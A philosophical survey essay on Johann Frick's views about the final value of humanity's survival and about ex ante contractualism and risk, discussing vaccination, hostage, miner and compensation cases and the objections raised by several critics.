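If the capacities are what matter, beings other than humans might have them. Finneron-Burns considers a future in which uploaded minds or conscious artificial intelligences replace us and continue to make art and scientific discoveries. She thinks humanity would have ended, because our kinship with other human beings matters to us, even if it doesn't matter from the point of view of the universe. Frick could appeal to Cohen's idea that we should not replace a valuable thing just because something else has the same good qualities. But he would then have to say what the valuable thing is, and how much it can change before we have replaced it.

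### Is humanity worth preserving?

Frick assumes without argument that humanity has final value. Mogensen gives two reasons to doubt this assumption, though it will seem safe to most readers. Cohen thought we should conserve things that are valuable on the whole, not everything with some valuable feature. An unjust social order isn't worth conserving just because it produced beautiful palaces. Humanity has remarkable capacities but is also capable of great evil. Mogensen cites Robert Nozick, who wrote that after the Holocaust it would no longer be a special tragedy if humankind ended.

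Mogensen's other doubt comes from the conservative attitude itself. If species and ecosystems also have final value, people who care about preserving them have a particular complaint against humanity, because it has driven many species to extinction. Over the last 500 years, extinction rates for mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians have been at least as high as those during the five great mass extinctions.

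These facts do not show that humanity lacks final value. A great painter's cruelty does not make the paintings worthless, and we have reason to preserve humanity's ability to recognise and repair what it has done. But the facts do make it risky to infer from our admirable capacities that our survival is worth having overall. Someone who values coral reefs for their own sake could accept Frick's second premise and still wonder whether humanity should be protected first.

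### How much would survival have to outweigh?

Frick also leaves open how strong the reason to preserve humanity is, and he accepts that other considerations can defeat it. If our more immediate descendants would have lives not worth living, he thinks this reason would presumably be "outweighed or cancelled".

Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues that the question of strength has no plausible answer. He groups Frick's theory with others that add some further value to the well-being of future people, such as Kaczmarek and Beard's view that we owe it to past people to make their sacrifices for posterity worthwhile. Fanciullo asks us to imagine a future in which everyone's life is barely worth living. We then make one life at a time slightly worse, so that it is no longer worth living, until no life is.

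Fanciullo expects these theorists to say that the first future is better than extinction and the last is worse, so their verdict must change somewhere in between. If it changes as soon as total well-being becomes negative, humanity's special value amounts to almost nothing, because a single barely good life could have made the difference. If it changes later, Fanciullo sees no principled reason for choosing any particular point. Calling some of these futures incommensurate with extinction doesn't help, because the futures must still become worse than extinction at some point.

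Fanciullo concedes that this doesn't show such views to be false. It may not even count heavily against them, since we face the same difficulty whenever we weigh different values. A city that protects an old library at some cost to public health cannot name the exact number of illnesses at which it should sell the building, but that doesn't mean the library is worthless. Fanciullo's preferred view gives a precise answer partly because it counts only the total well-being of future lives.

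Total well-being is also an odd reference point for Frick, who denies that happy lives make the world better. He has to weigh humanity's final value against the miserable lives, and it is unclear what role the happy ones should play. Nils Holtug raised a version of this problem for the Asymmetry in 2004. Some of the billions of future people will surely be miserable. If their misery counts against creating them, but everyone else's happiness does not count in favor of creating them, extinction seems better than survival.

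Mogensen shows that greediness helps Frick here, because a happy life can cancel out a bad one without itself making the world better. Suppose Afryea exists at welfare level 5, and compare adding two people at 1 with adding the same two people at −1 and 5. The first addition is neutral. The second is better than the first, because one person gains 4 while the other loses only 2. So the second addition does not make the world worse, even though it includes a miserable life.

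But greedy neutrality can cancel good things too. If Afryea exists alone at 5, as before, adding Beom-seok at 5 is neutral, so it does not make the world better. An outcome with Afryea at 6 and Beom-seok at 1 is worse than one with both at 5, so it cannot be better than Afryea alone at 5, even though she gains and Beom-seok's life is worth living. Mogensen worries that billions of happy future lives might cancel the final value of humanity's survival in the same way, in which case extinction would not be worse than survival.

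Frick could reply that his argument is about our reasons, and that we can have reason to preserve something valuable even if doing so doesn't make the world better overall. That would save his conclusion, but many people who fear extinction think it would make the world worse. If he instead relies on his later view to avoid greediness, Holtug's problem becomes pressing again, because happy lives could no longer cancel miserable ones. Humanity's final value might then have to outweigh all the misery in its future by itself.

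## When can a risky policy be justified to each person?

Frick's work on risk concerns people who already exist. Many useful policies, such as building bridges, running airlines and vaccinating a population, will almost certainly kill a few of the people they affect, though nobody can tell beforehand who will die. In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Frick asks how we could justify such a policy to everyone, including the people it will kill.

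The question is awkward for contractualists because they do not add up different people's complaints. Air travel, for example, occasionally injures someone on the ground when part of a plane falls off. If we measure complaints by the harm people end up suffering, the injured person has a far stronger complaint than any passenger who would have to take the train if flying were banned. The number of passengers makes no difference, so it seems we would have to ban flying.

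Scanlon originally measured complaints in this way, which philosophers call ex post contractualism because it judges a policy by how people fare after the event. Frick defends ex ante contractualism, which judges a policy by each person's prospects beforehand. On this view, harms and benefits count in proportion to their probability, so a complaint against a 1 in 1,000 chance of death is a thousandth as strong as a complaint against certain death. Scanlon has since changed his position and credited an earlier version of Frick's article, as Rüger notes in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018).

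### The vaccination cases

Suppose a virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them, and we can produce only one vaccine. Frick's cases involve three candidates:

- **Vaccine 1** saves every child, but the virus will permanently paralyse one of each child's legs.
- **Vaccine 2** gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying because the vaccine does not work. The children's chances are independent of one another.
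- **Vaccine 3** leaves 999,000 children unharmed but is useless for 1,000 others, whom we can already identify by their genes.

In one case we choose between Vaccines 1 and 2, and in the other between Vaccines 1 and 3. We would expect 1,000 deaths from either of the riskier vaccines. Rüger sets out what the two views imply, and adds a comparison between Vaccines 2 and 3:

| Choice | Ex post contractualism | Ex ante contractualism |
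|---|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 or 2 | Vaccine 1 | Vaccine 2 |
| Vaccine 1 or 3 | Vaccine 1 | Vaccine 1 |
| Vaccine 2 or 3 | Probably no preference | Vaccine 2 |

From the ex post point of view, a child who dies has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg, whether or not we knew beforehand which child would die. From the ex ante point of view, a 0.1% risk of death is a smaller burden than the certain loss of the use of a leg, so nobody has a strong complaint against Vaccine 2, even though we know that someone will die. With Vaccine 3, we know beforehand which 1,000 children it cannot help. They face certain death, so they can object at full strength.

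Frick's main argument for Vaccine 2 starts with a single child, Clara. If we cared only about her, we would give her Vaccine 2. Rüger illustrates this kind of reasoning by valuing a healthy life at 10, a life with one paralysed leg at 8, and death at 0. Vaccine 1 is then worth 8 to the child, and Vaccine 2 is worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. Now suppose we learn of a second child in the same position, then a third. Their interests never conflict, so what was right for Clara should still be right for a million children. Whatever happens, we can tell each child that, when we had to choose, we did what was best for them.

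An ex post contractualist can reply that, with a million children, someone will almost certainly die. Frick asks how this could strengthen any particular child's complaint. If Clara took the gamble alone and died, she would have no good complaint against our choice. It is odd to think she would have one in the larger group just because another child would have died if she had been lucky. Frick thinks the reply is a disguised form of aggregation, because it combines the complaints of different children who die in different possible outcomes.

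An example in Steuwer's *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (2021) supports Frick here. In it, everyone in California will lose a little finger unless the authorities treat the water with a chemical. The treatment gives each person an independent 1 in 40 million chance of dying. Across the state's 40 million people, the chance that at least one dies is about 63%. In Santa Barbara County, with 450,000 residents, it is just over 1%. Ex post contractualists may therefore have to forbid the state government to use the chemical while allowing every county to use it. This is a serious problem for their view, since each resident faces the same risk whoever decides.

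### Does it matter whether we can identify the victims?

Other cases count against Frick's view. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen (2019) discusses one that Sophia Reibetanz Moreau devised. A hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains an unexploded mine, and one of them is certain to set it off. Only you can remove it, but going out in bad weather will give you pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the injury from the mine. Each labourer has a 1% chance of that injury, so each has a complaint only a tenth as strong as yours. By ex ante reasoning, you may stay in bed. Yet one of the labourers is going to be badly hurt, and it seems irrelevant that you don't know which.

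Frick thinks our ignorance can be relevant to whether a risky policy is justified to each person. Suppose a test could show which children a vaccine will fail, but the test is extremely expensive. He thinks we may then give the vaccine without testing, because there are limits to what anyone can expect us to spend on finding out about their particular case.

Rüger argues that this makes too much depend on what we happen to know. In one example, there are two vaccines, each useless for a different group of 1,000 children with a particular gene. A computer fault has hidden the test results, so we pick the first vaccine at random. Then someone recovers the records for that vaccine. Its victims can now object at full strength, so Frick's view seems to require us to switch to the second vaccine, whose victims are still unknown. But the vaccines haven't changed, and switching would only leave a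 different 1,000 children unprotected.

Rüger's main example involves a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. We have to let him shoot either at the one box made of ordinary glass, which will kill the hostage inside, or at the other 25, whose thicker glass will stop the bullets but shatter and leave the hostages slightly disfigured for life. The disfigured hostages will be at 9.5 on a scale where full health is 10 and death is 0. If we can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists will spare her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has an expected level of about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. By ex ante reasoning, we should then let him kill whoever is in the weak box. Rüger sees this as sacrificing one person to spare others a much smaller harm, which is what contractualists wanted to avoid. Frick can insist that every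 hostage would ask us to let the villain shoot at the weak box, but the hostage inside it would ask for this only because they don't know where they are.

Steuwer proposes an "objective" ex ante view that avoids this result. This view considers the real chance that a particular person will be harmed, whatever we know about it. "The hostage in the weak box" already refers to one definite person, who is certain to die if the villain shoots at that box. The same is true of a child with a gene that makes a vaccine useless. Steuwer calls such victims "doomed". If a random mutation will decide which children a vaccine fails, its victims are merely "luckless", since each had a good chance of escaping. On this view, we can discount the complaints of the luckless but not those of the doomed.

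On Steuwer's view, however, whether we may vaccinate people can depend on the biological mechanism behind a rare side effect. Steuwer accepts this, but Frick argues that the difference between real chance and mere ignorance is morally irrelevant. Steuwer's view gives a better answer about the hostages, but if hidden predispositions cause most rare side effects, it rules out many of the policies Frick wants to defend.

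### Lotteries and the decomposition test

Ex ante reasoning also seems to permit some appalling policies. Suppose the state picks a few people at random and forces them into painful and dangerous medical experiments. If the discoveries save enough lives, the policy improves everyone's prospects before the draw. Scanlon originally rejected the ex ante approach for this reason.

Frick responds with what he calls the decomposition test, which requires each voluntary act in a policy to be justifiable to each person at the time someone performs it. Drawing the names might pass, but carrying out the experiments would not, because by then the researchers know who is on the operating table, and that person's prospects are terrible. Vaccination passes because a doctor giving a child Vaccine 2 still does not know whether it will fail, and it remains the best option for that child.

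Steuwer shows the appeal and limits of the decomposition test with a wartime story told by Anatol Rapoport, who could not vouch for its truth. Pilots at an Allied air base in the Pacific had only a 1 in 4 chance of surviving their missions. The commanders could have raised every pilot's chance before the draw to 1 in 2 by drawing lots and sending half the pilots on one-way missions, with more bombs and too little fuel to return, but they refused. The test explains why they were right, since after the draw they would have been ordering particular pilots to their deaths.

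In Steuwer's variation, all the pilots take off, and nobody knows which planes carry the bombs. No one can identify the losers when the commanders give the order, so Frick's view may allow the plan. Steuwer finds it just as objectionable, though this is less obvious, because a pilot who wanted to survive would have good reason to ask for it. But the variation shows that Frick's test protects people only once someone can identify them.

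### One trapped miner or many future accidents

In the choice between Vaccines 1 and 2, the same option is best for everyone beforehand. Often, though, people's interests conflict from the start. Frick imagines a miner, Gareth, trapped in a collapsed shaft. We can spend our funds either to rescue him or on safety work that would reduce the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 other miners. The safety work would save two lives on average, but Gareth would die.

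Frick thinks contractualists should rescue Gareth. If there were only one other miner, saving Gareth from almost certain death would clearly matter more than reducing that miner's risk by two percentage points. Each of the 100 miners has the same claim as that one miner, and contractualists do not add claims together. Frick takes this as a principled reason to prioritize identified lives over "statistical" lives, which we expect to save without knowing whose they are.

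He also argues that ex post contractualists must choose the safety work. Gareth's death and a later miner's death give rise to equally strong complaints, and Scanlon lets numbers break ties. Rüger replies that two deaths is only the expected number. The chance that at least two miners would die for lack of the safety work is about 60%, and an ex post contractualist can take that uncertainty into account.

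A bigger problem for Frick is that his reasoning gives the same answer however many miners there are. With a million miners, the safety work would save about 20,000 lives, yet no individual miner would have a stronger complaint than before. Frick concedes that ex ante contractualism "goes too far" here, and he thinks we can solve the problem only "by scaling back the ambitions of contractualism as a moral theory". This is presumably the modesty that the Kavka/UCI Prize committee had in mind. On the scaled-back view, Gareth's claim is still a reason to rescue him, but the much greater loss of life is a different kind of reason and can outweigh it. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, had similarly concluded that even if ex ante contractualism cannot provide a complete ethics of risk, it identifies considerations that any such ethics must include.

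Scanlon limited his theory to what we owe to each other, but he thought it covered all of that part of morality. Frick thinks that even there it must be supplemented with other moral considerations. Rüger objects that ex post contractualists can supplement their view in the same way. They can say that a million paralysed legs are worse overall than 1,000 deaths, and so choose Vaccine 2 after all. This weakens Frick's case against them, but the two views still differ. Ex post contractualists would have to admit that they were overriding the justified complaints of the children who die, whereas Frick can say that those children have no such complaint.

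Suikkanen tries to combine the two views without bringing in outside considerations. On this combined view, people judge a policy by the harms that actually result, without discounting them for how unlikely they were, but they can also object to the risks they had to live with. If someone plays Russian roulette on you and the gun doesn't go off, you still have a complaint. A principle of always rescuing people like Gareth, even when this leads to thousands of later deaths, would expose everyone to serious risks throughout their lives. A miner who dies in a later accident can object to both the death and the risk, and Suikkanen thinks these objections together outweigh Gareth's. With only 100 miners, the added risk is slight, and Gareth has the stronger objection because he can also complain that people abandoned him after assuring him that they would help.

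The combined view gives the answers Frick wants, but largely because Suikkanen can choose how much weight to give to risk. He acknowledges that some version of it will fit whatever we believe about when to save the larger group. In the vaccination case, the view also has the strange implication that it favours Vaccine 2 only if even a child who will die from that choice has a stronger objection to Vaccine 1, which would have saved the child's life. Suikkanen gets this result by counting the certainty of paralysis as a serious risk in addition to the paralysis itself, which looks like counting the same harm twice.

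### What do we owe people who are unlucky?

In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) argues that the ex ante view cannot explain why we must compensate victims properly. In one example, Jeb is an Amish farmer who gets no benefit from air travel. He is one of ten million such people living under flight paths, each with a 1 in a million lifetime chance of severe injury from falling debris. Debris hits Jeb, and he loses an arm.

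Suppose $500,000 would fully compensate for an injury like this. We could promise that sum to anyone injured by debris, or we could pay each of the ten million people 50 cents in advance and nothing more. The expected value to each person is the same, so ex ante contractualists seem to have no reason to prefer the first scheme. If we raised the advance payment to $1, they would have to prefer the second. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb that he has already been paid.

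One reply is that people are risk-averse and would rather have the insurance. Endörfer answers that a larger advance payment, such as $10,000, would change their minds, and that the cost to each contributor might be small if enough people shared it. But ten million payments of $10,000 come to $100 billion, or $1,000 from each of 100 million passengers, which hardly seems small. Compensating the ten people we expect debris to injure would cost each passenger five cents. Still, the risk is so small that a much lower advance payment would probably persuade them.

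Frick's decomposition test suggests a better reply. Refusing to help Jeb after the accident is a separate act, and by then everyone knows who has lost an arm. Jeb would lose a great deal if we refused, and each contributor would lose very little if we paid, so we could not justify the refusal to him.

Endörfer considers a similar reply, that we have a duty to aid the injured, and raises a dilemma for it. If the aid is modest, Jeb is still much worse off than he needs to be. If it is as generous as full compensation, ex post contractualists can permit air travel too, and the ex ante view is no longer less restrictive than theirs. This objection seems right about injuries that money can make up for. But no payment could make up for a child's death, so Frick's view is still less restrictive in the vaccination case.

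### Who is asking for a justification?

In all these cases, the strength of a person's complaint depends on what happens or might happen to them. In *What We Owe to Hypocrites* (2016), Frick considers whether the force of a justification can also depend on who is speaking, which he calls "the speaker-relativity of justification". Suppose a man who often drives home drunk demands that his neighbour justify speeding past his house. The neighbour is putting him in danger, but could fairly ask how he can object to a risk he imposes on others.

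Such cases are awkward for Scanlon, who assesses objections by asking what anyone in a certain position would have reason to object to. The drunk driver's children are in the same danger from the speeding car as he is, and they could make the same complaint without hypocrisy.
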